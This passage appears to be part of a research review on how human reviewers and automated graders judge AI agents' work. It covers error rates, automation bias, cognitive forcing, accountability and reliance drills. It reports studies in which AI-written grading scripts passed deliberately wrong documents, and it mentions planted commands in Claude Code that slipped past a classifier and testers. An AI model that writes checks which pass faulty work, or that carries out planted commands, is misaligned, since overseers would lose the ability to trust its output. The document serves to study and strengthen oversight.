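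More than half of that estimate comes from the three good runs that both graders had failed. If the person had found only one such run, the estimate would have been about 10%, and if they had found six, it would have been about 26%. A second labeller agreed with the first on 93.2% of the runs that both felt sure about.

The table applies four of these shares to an apparent false-accept rate of 58%, again assuming that reviewers accept 90% of good work. The 4% is METR's one issue in 27, the 14% and 21% come from the two OSWorld audits, and the 39% is the less favourable reading of Datacurve's figure.

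| Share of rejections that are wrong | True false-accept rate | Share of overruled rejections where the reviewer was right |
|---|---|---|
| **4%** | 57% | 6% |
| **14%** | 53% | 22% |
| **21%** | 49% | 33% |
| **39%** | 38% | 61% |

Based on the OSWorld figures, the reviewer would be right in roughly a quarter to a third of disagreements. The true false-accept rate would still be about one half, so grader errors of this size would explain only a small part of a high apparent false-accept rate.

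Researchers may underestimate *w* if they trust a grader by default. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects in graders its researchers had built, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. They noticed some of the defects because several separately written programs all failed in the same way, which is more likely when the expected answer is wrong. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the physicists who had contributed the tasks read failed runs and found that 9 were good. That is 5% of all 168 runs, so the share among failed runs must be higher.

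Some graders give different verdicts on the same work. In *Veritas* (2026), an AI judge that graded 500 tasks changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of them, and in 47 it rejected a correct answer after a change of wording. When a reviewer disagrees with a judge like this, running the judge again may remove the disagreement.

### When human approval is the error

Audits can also find that the person was wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a single expert reviewed 30 human-approved runs and judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The expert followed the researchers' own guidelines, which may have been stricter than the original annotators' instructions. With only 30 runs, the true share of failures could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%.

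The researchers also tested how people respond to an automated verdict. They hired annotators to judge 106 other runs, with at least two people per run. The annotators first decided alone whether the agent had succeeded. They then saw an AI grader's verdict, scores and reasoning, and could revise their decision. They changed 34 judgements, about one in six, and 31 of the changes were from success to failure.

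One annotator described trusting an agent that had set all the right filters when searching for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but the grader found a cheaper car in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator said these cases discouraged "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". This fits the plausibility account, since a methodical process had made a wrong result look right.

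The changes could also reflect deference to the grader. Nobody independently re-judged the 31 runs, and every annotator saw real verdicts, so there is no way to tell how many would have changed their minds in response to a false one. However, annotators did not simply follow the grader. It had failed 62% of the runs they considered successful before seeing its verdicts, and 35% of the runs they considered successful afterwards.

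Agreement can be misleading when judges see the automated grader's verdict. In *TeamBench* (2026), three language models labelled 285 runs as passes or failures. Kappa was 0.74 when they could see the verdict and 0.07, hardly better than chance, when they could not. People may be less suggestible, but an audit in which the auditors see the verdict cannot provide independent support for the grader. It may also introduce automation bias in the grader's favour.

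### Maintainers who refuse work that passes the tests

In METR's March 2026 study, maintainers accepted AI patches far less often than the patches passed the automated tests. The gap was 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 points after METR adjusted for the maintainers' 68% approval rate on human-written patches.

Together, the two gaps imply that the tests passed roughly 58% of the AI's attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. METR divided the 23% by 0.68 to get about 33%, reasoning that maintainers who refuse a third of acceptable human patches probably refuse a third of acceptable AI patches too. But the division is exact only if maintainers never approve an unacceptable patch. If they approved 10% of the unacceptable patches that had passed the tests, the adjusted figure would be about 29%, and the gap would be about 28 points.

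Many of the refused human patches were nearly good enough. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They also had to judge old issues without their usual automated checks, and nothing they approved would enter the project. In contrast, the developers who merged their own agents' changes with failing checks had automated results, and those changes did enter the project.

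The standard for a correct patch determines whether the tests were too lenient or the maintainers too strict. A patch that fixes the problem with messy code is correct if judged by the program's behaviour, but not if it must be ready to merge. In METR's 2025 study, three of the four patches that passed the tests had the main function right, but none of the four was ready to merge. METR estimated that they would need 26 minutes of repairs on average. Refusing those three patches would be a false reject if only behaviour counts, but if patches must be ready to merge, the tests wrongly passed all four.

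Researchers studying reviewers have to decide what counts as correct before they count anyone's errors. They can't assume that maintainers with high standards for style would also catch a subtle fault in the program's behaviour.

### When reviewers and graders make related mistakes

The correction assumes that reviewers' decisions are independent of the grader's verdict once we know whether the work is good. In the example, this means reviewers accept 90% of the 70 good pieces that the grader rejects, the same rate as for other good work.

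That may be untrue if reviewers and graders dislike the same things. A script may fail a solution for being unusual, and a reviewer may distrust it for the same reason. If reviewers accepted only half of the 70 good pieces, they would accept 185 of the 370 rejected pieces. The apparent rate would be 50%, the same as the true rate, but the formula would wrongly reduce it to 41%.

We can calculate a range for how often the reviewers were wrong without assuming independence. If reviewers accept 213 of the 370 rejected pieces and an audit finds that 70 of the 370 are good, at least 143 of the accepted pieces must be bad, and all 213 could be. The true false-accept rate among the 300 bad pieces is then between 48% and 71%, and the reviewers were right in between 0% and 33% of the disagreements.

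The assumption also fails if reviewers can see the grader's verdict and it influences them. Suppose a visible rejection leads them to accept only 20% of bad pieces and 50% of good ones. They would accept 95 of the 370 rejected pieces, an apparent rate of 26%. Someone who still assumed they accept 90% of good work would calculate a true rate of 11% instead of 20%. The correction requires the acceptance rate for good work shown with a rejection, which researchers can measure only by including such work in the study.

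The example also assumes that the grader catches every bad piece, and some graders catch very little. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 scripts that AI coding models had written to check office documents for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. All had passed the usual test by giving full marks to a correct reference document. The researchers then changed the most important number in each document to a wrong one. None of the scripts failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 reduced the score by at most 10.7%. *Veritas* mentions a grader for a genetics task that did not penalise an agent for listing genes that did not belong.

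Suppose the grader in the example misses 60 of the 300 bad pieces, and these have subtler faults. Reviewers accept 70% of the 60 and 45% of the other 240. That is still 150 in total, so the true false-accept rate is still 50%. But the only bad pieces among the rejected work are now the 240 with more obvious faults, so the corrected rate is 45%. No adjustment based only on rejected work can recover the difference.

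Researchers could avoid most of these assumptions by auditing reviewers the way Pham-Dinh and colleagues audited their two graders. They would randomly sample work from each of the four combinations of human and automated verdicts, ask experts to judge it without seeing either verdict, and weight the results by the size of each group. The experts' judgments would directly show how often the reviewer was right to accept work that the grader rejected, and would reveal faults in the work that both accepted.

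## Experiments on time limits and on the reviewer's role

An audit can show how often reviewers wrongly accepted work that a grader rejected. To reduce those errors, an employer also needs to know what would change if reviewers had more time or a different role. Experiments that vary one of these conditions are the best evidence, but most involve medical judgements or short office tasks, so applying their results to an agent's code or financial model takes some guesswork.

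### A ten-second limit on expert judgement

The experiment on reading answers gave everyone three minutes, so it could not show what the limit changed. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared the same people with and without a time limit. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on others.

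The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, but the expert switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The table gives errors as average distances from the true share, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Error without AI** | 13.55 | 15.29 |
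| **Error with AI** | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| **Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Error in those 19 cases** | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| **Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 to 1)** | 0.49 | 0.55 |

With or without the countdown, experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases. The false-accept rate would be higher, because the 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. For example, if the AI had wrongly contradicted a correct estimate 100 times in all, the experts would have followed it in 38% of those cases.

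When experts followed wrong advice, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.79 points under the countdown and 19.42 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak because each average comes from only 19 cases, which vary widely. If the cases are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points smaller under the countdown to 21 points larger. The AI may also have made bigger mistakes on the images where experts followed it under the countdown.

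The countdown had no statistically significant main effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.19). Without AI, errors rose by about 1.7 points under the countdown, but this was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in one direction.

The clearest effect was on the weight that experts gave to the AI's estimate, which rose from 0.49 to 0.55 (*p* = 0.005). This weight is the size of the change in an expert's estimate, divided by the sum of that change and the remaining gap to the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI say 60% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. But any change counts as reliance, even a move away from the AI's estimate. An expert who went from 20% to 10% after seeing the same 60% would still score 0.17. Hurried estimates probably vary more between rounds, which would raise the score even if the AI had no more influence.

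The 7% figure has a similar problem, because experts disagree considerably about tumour-cell percentages and some might have moved their estimates across the 25% line on a second viewing without any advice. A group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) appears to be a second analysis of the same experiment. It examines cases where the expert and the AI were both wrong in the same direction. Experts gave more weight to the AI when its estimate was close to their own, and they were more confident in the result. This confirmation bias seemed slightly weaker under the countdown, but the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that hurried experts may follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

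Earlier results on time pressure conflict too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. They also cite a software-testing study in which time pressure did not significantly increase the use of tests that confirm what the tester expects.

### Workload described and workload imposed

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure at work usually comes from the number of items waiting for review. A reviewer with thirty pull requests can spend an hour on one and a minute on each of several others. A separate countdown for each image prevents reviewers from saving time for the riskiest work.

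*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments, one of which varied workload. In it, 279 people played a customer-service representative checking an AI-written refund report that left out the customer's mention of a missing charger. The researchers told some participants that they had several urgent tasks waiting and others that they had only a few requests and no pressing deadlines. They also varied how detailed the refund procedure was and how much responsibility participants had for checking the AI's work.

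A heavy workload did not by itself increase complacency, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. People who felt less responsible for checking scored higher on complacency, and this link was strongest when the workload was heavy and the procedure detailed. The link disappeared when the workload was heavy and the procedure simple. This interaction between responsibility, workload and procedure was only just significant. The study reported complacency and willingness to check, but not how many people noticed the missing charger. Participants also only read that they had a full inbox, which may not have the same effect as actually having one.

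The software company that doubled its output increased its reviewers' workload, but it also expanded automated review over the same period, so its records cannot isolate the effect of workload. An experiment could give reviewers the same set of agent-written changes, with a quota of either five or fifteen an hour, and let them divide their time as they liked. Including correct changes would show whether hurried reviewers become more lenient or worse at telling good work from bad.

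### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes people think for themselves. In its best-known form, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which should keep them from using the AI's answer as a starting point.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors, though the paper calls them all physicians. Half saw the AI's classification before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation,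 but they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound waves also came from a different recording than the audio.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Over the whole experiment, people who judged first were about as accurate as those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, where the AI's answer was always wrong, those who judged first were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for the others. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake in that block meant accepting the AI's answer, so the false-accept rates were 47.9% for those who judged first and 35.4% for the others.

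The evidence is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm. The gap in the last block is little more than one recording in ten, and with 24 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The paper reports a significant interaction (*p* = 0.037), which means that the difference between the groups changed over the four blocks, but this does not establish how large the difference was in any one block.

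The group that judged first also showed how accurate participants were without the AI, and this accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block. From the second block onwards, participants' accuracy with the AI was below this unaided level, so many of them must have given up correct answers. Their confidence in their own first answers declined during the experiment even though the answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. The procedure may also have contributed, because participants saw the AI's answer after giving their own.

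These results differ from those of an influential experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Schlicker and colleagues cite as a reason for trying the method. In that experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

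When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the three cognitive-forcing conditions. The share who named the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with cognitive forcing, still well below the 49% among people without AI. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the benefit cannot be credited specifically to judging first.

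Cognitive forcing probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. Overall accuracy on the ingredient was almost the same with it (57%) as without it (56%), even though people did much better with it when the AI was wrong. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which is roughly what we would expect if people rejected more correct suggestions. The benefit on wrong suggestions was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

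The results may differ because people could confirm their own judgement more easily with meals than with heart murmurs. The AI misjudged meals because it overlooked an ingredient that anyone could see on the plate. A faint heart murmur is harder to be sure of, especially for a student, and someone who is unsure may well defer to a system with an impressive record. If this is right, judging first should help most where the reviewer can point to the evidence, such as a figure that does not match its source.

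In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record their own estimate, then see the AI's output with links to its sources, compare the two and write down their conclusion. They have not tested the procedure on accountants. They warn that a mistaken first estimate can itself anchor an accountant's judgment, and that compulsory checks can become a formality or lead people to reject sound advice.

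Judging first also takes a lot of time when the work is long. A doctor can classify a heart sound in under a minute, but a reviewer might need days to build an independent version of a financial model, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. For such work, a reviewer could write down a few expectations beforehand, such as the likely range of the result or the three cases that a function must handle.

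### Questions about the AI's plan

Another way to make reviewers think is to ask them something specific about the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this on the kind of material office workers receive from AI. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including analysing product reviews, reorganising the minutes of a council meeting and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so the errors carried over into those three drafts.

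Participants first rated how ready the work was. Depending on their group, they then answered one question about the plan, answered two, or just clicked "Proceed". For one of these questions, they had to choose a step and identify what the AI must have assumed about the project. For the other, they had to pick the most important step and work out what would happen if it failed or changed. Afterwards, all participants rated the work again and wrote feedback.

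The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental workload. Asking both brought no further benefit and may have been counterproductive. Yet participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, so an employer that chose between the two by asking its reviewers would probably have picked the less effective one.

The result makes sense because the errors were in the plans, where a wrong step often comes from a wrong assumption. A question about assumptions therefore directs attention close to the error. The researchers deliberately excluded cases where an AI carries out a sound plan badly. Many faults in agents' code are of that kind, including the `<=` in the class-times function, and a question about the plan might not expose them.

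The experiment also included two tasks without planted errors, which can be used to check whether the questions led people to find fault with sound work. One was a warm-up with a 45-word draft, so any estimate of false rejections depends mainly on a single essay. Participants could also earn a bonus for good feedback, which may have encouraged criticism in every group.

### Making reviewers answerable for their checks

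Before language models existed, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through everything they have. *Black Box Warning*, an article about the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes this argument. Holding people accountable might counteract this effect by giving them a personal reason to look for faults.

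Le and Kunz tested the idea in all six of their experiments, which had 1,370 participants in total. In the first, 200 people played marketing staff who had to accept or reject four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. One falsely said that the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order when only orders of $50 or more qualified. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. They told the others to do only a basic check, with no review by a manager.

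People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and people who scored higher on complacency were more likely to accept the false posts. Each extra point of complacency was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the post about opening hours and 60% higher odds of accepting the one about shipping. Two more experiments found the same links between accountability, complacency and acceptance. One, with 160 retail workers, used a report containing invented praise for a product's colours. The other used an email that wrongly extended an online car offer to the showroom.

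Le and Kunz's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency. Their analyses use people's ratings of how accountable they felt, which were not randomly assigned. Conscientious people may feel more accountable, be less complacent and catch more errors whatever their instructions say. In the first three experiments, accountability had no significant direct effect on the acceptance of false material once complacency was taken into account.

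The implied effect of the instructions is also modest. In the experiment with the four posts, the stricter instructions raised felt accountability by only 0.44 points. Based on the paper's coefficients, the resulting change in complacency would raise a 50% chance of accepting the false opening hours to about 52% under the looser instructions. In the experiment with the car offer, where the instructions changed felt accountability by 2.76 points, the same calculation gives an increase from 50% to about 57%.

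Complacency was not significantly linked to accepting the two accurate posts. This is mildly encouraging, since accountability might have led nervous reviewers to reject everything. But the test used only two short posts, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in false rejections. The accountability was also imaginary, because no manager was going to read the posts. A reviewer who could lose a client might check more carefully or reject anything unusual to be safe.

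What people are accountable for may matter. In another of the experiments, participants handled a warranty claim for a television. The AI's letter blamed the customer's power supply, although a diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. The researchers told some participants that their employer would assess them on following company procedure, and others that it would assess them on the result. Among those assessed on procedure, complacent people were more inclined to rely on the faulty letter, but complacency made no detectable difference among those assessed on results.

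The paper interprets this as a reason to assess people on results. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how inclined they were overall to rely on the letter, so the experiment does not show that assessment by results led to fewer errors. Assessment by results also has the same weakness as a bonus for correct work, because a reviewer who approves everything will usually do well. An employer can at least observe procedure immediately, though a completed checklist does not prove that the reviewer examined the work.

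### Doing the work or only signing it off

A person who worked with an agent from the beginning knows which choices it made and which alternatives it dropped, while someone who receives only the finished work has to reconstruct them. The person who was involved throughout will probably find some faults more easily but also be more attached to the result.

The experiments described so far reveal little about this difference, partly because of their design. To compare reviewers fairly, researchers need to show everyone the same output. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fixed the plans and drafts beforehand and did not let anyone do the writing tasks by hand. As a result, every participant was signing off on work, including those who would normally do it themselves. In an alternative design, one group would work through a task with an agent while another waited, and both would then receive the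 same final version containing a planted error. The first group might notice the substitution, but researchers could compare the two groups.

In practice, signing off can involve little scrutiny. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. There are no comparable figures for clinicians who read the tracings without a computer, so these results do not show what difference the reviewer's role made.

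What reviewers must do after finding a fault may be as important as their part in producing the work. Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. A developer who must repair whatever they reject has the same reason to let a doubtful change through. Sending rejected work back to the agent or to a colleague would remove that reason, but reviewers might then reject more work that is sound, because rejecting it would take them little effort. An employer that tried this should measure both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

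The accounting protocol is a compromise between the two roles. The person who signs must have made an estimate, compared the AI's claims with their sources and recorded why they accepted or rejected the advice. Huang and colleagues say that professional responsibility requires a human signatory, but that only a test can show whether keeping one makes the accounts more accurate.

### Adding a second reviewer

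One participant in the interview study *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described an existing system in which an assistant and a senior physician both review findings, and saw it as protection against relying entirely on AI. This account does not show how many AI errors the second physician catches.

A simple calculation shows what a second reviewer could achieve at best. The reviewer in the earlier example accepted 50% of bad work and 90% of good work. If a second reviewer has the same error rates, makes independent mistakes and can also veto the work, the two will accept only 25% of the bad work and 81% of the good work. This halves the false-accept rate but nearly doubles the false-reject rate, from 10% to 19%. If 70 of every 100 pieces are good, the share of accepted work that is wrong falls from 19% to about 12%, but the reviewers reject about six more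 good pieces and do twice as many reviews.

Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If half of the bad pieces fool every reviewer and the other half fool none, a second reviewer will catch nothing new. Something close to this happened with the planted commands in Claude Code, where the testers caught almost nothing that the classifier had missed. A second reviewer with different knowledge or tools should add more than one who repeats the first reviewer's checks.

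Each reviewer may also check less because the other exists. Le and Kunz examined a related possibility with 250 people who played clinic coordinators. An AI-written schedule had left out a break the doctor had requested. Participants who scored higher on complacency were less willing to check the AI's output, but this link appeared only among those who read that they worked as part of a team, and not among those who read that they worked alone. The two descriptions also differed in how much an error would matter, and the study measured willingness to check rather than whether anyone found the missing break. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that a second reviewer would make the first one careless.

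Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided would reduce this risk. An employer could also compare the two independently recorded decisions to see how often both reviewers accept the same faults.

### Planted errors as a continuing test

Most of the experiments above used planted errors to measure reviewers once. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations test people this way regularly. In a reliance drill, someone puts mistakes into AI-generated advice to test whether the people who use the advice recognise them. The paper discusses reasons for and against such drills but does not report a trial of them.

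Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trusting an AI's advice when one would have made a better decision alone. Missing a planted error therefore doesn't prove over-reliance, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. An employer could check for this by giving some reviewers the same task without the advice. If they also get it wrong, training or a different reviewer would be more useful than a warning about trust.

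Drills also take time to produce reliable figures. A reviewer who misses 10 of 20 planted errors has a measured false-accept rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. If one piece in twenty contains a planted error, those 20 results take 400 reviews to collect. An employer could estimate a whole team's rate fairly quickly, but it should hesitate to rank individuals.

Planted errors do not measure false rejections. A reviewer who learns that drills are under way could pass every one by rejecting anything doubtful, much as bursts of extra targets raised false alarms in visual search. Drills should therefore include some work that experts have already confirmed is correct, to measure how often reviewers reject it. Whoever runs the drills must also keep the planted errors from reaching customers, which may be difficult when other people or agents start using work before its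 review is complete.

### Showing reviewers the grader's result

An employer with an automated grader can show its result to reviewers or withhold it. For AI-produced work, the most direct evidence on the effect of showing it comes from the annotators who judged 106 computer-use runs. They became stricter after seeing an AI grader's verdict, but nobody established how many of their changed judgements were correct.

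The AI in the heart-sound trial did much the same job as a grader, labelling each recording normal or abnormal. Until the last block, most of its mistakes were false alarms, like those of a test suite that rejects good code. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants were right 81.45% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. When it became less reliable, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided standard. Seeing the AI's verdict therefore did not let participants combine its strengths with their own.

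The first block's figures also imply that the two groups together rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers. The AI was right on nine recordings in ten. To reach 81.45% accuracy, participants must have rejected about 10% of its correct answers if they always accepted its one mistake, and about 21% if they always caught it.

A reviewer may turn down good work after seeing a false rejection, as the Greek teachers left good exercises with marks that were too low, or stop checking after seeing a false pass, as several participants in the class-times experiment did. The reviewer can't tell from a pass or fail alone whether it is wrong. Showing which test failed, with the input and the expected result, would let the reviewer compare the failure with the task's requirements. Researchers could test this by including some verdicts they know are wrong and comparing three groups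 of reviewers: one that sees only the verdict, one that also sees the evidence, and one that sees neither.

### Comparing the designs

The table lists what is known about each design for finished AI work, as opposed to diagnoses or single answers.

| Design | Test on AI-produced deliverables | Effect on bad work accepted | Cost in false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging first** | Proposed for accounting; tested on heart sounds and meals | Mixed | Accuracy about 5 points lower when the AI was right about meals, across three forms of cognitive forcing |
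| **Question about assumptions** | Yes, on plans and drafts by Ghosh and colleagues | Less over-reliance | Depends mainly on one error-free essay |
| **Accountability** | Yes, in scenarios by Le and Kunz | Small and indirect | No significant change on two accurate posts |
| **Doing the work as well as approving it** | No direct comparison | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Second reviewer** | Existing practice; one scenario measured willingness to check | Halved at best in the worked example | From 10% to 19% in the same example |
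| **Regular planted errors** | Proposed by Hunter and colleagues | Unknown | Measurable only if drills include correct work |
| **Showing the grader's result** | Yes, on 106 agent runs | More verdicts of failure | Unknown, because nobody re-judged the changed verdicts |

The question about assumptions has the best support among these because it worked on realistic drafts and took little effort, though it was tested in only one experiment with three planted errors, all in plans. The evidence for accountability covers more people and more kinds of work, but it comes from imagined jobs and relies heavily on how people described themselves.

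The choice of design also depends on what the review is meant to achieve. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was reliable and the second when it was not. For an agent's finished work, the equivalent of the first standard is that review should leave fewer serious mistakes than releasing everything the grader passes. To meet it, reviewers must catch faults that the grader misses without rejecting too much good work. A trial of any of these designs should therefore include a group of work that no person reviews and for which the grader's verdict is final.
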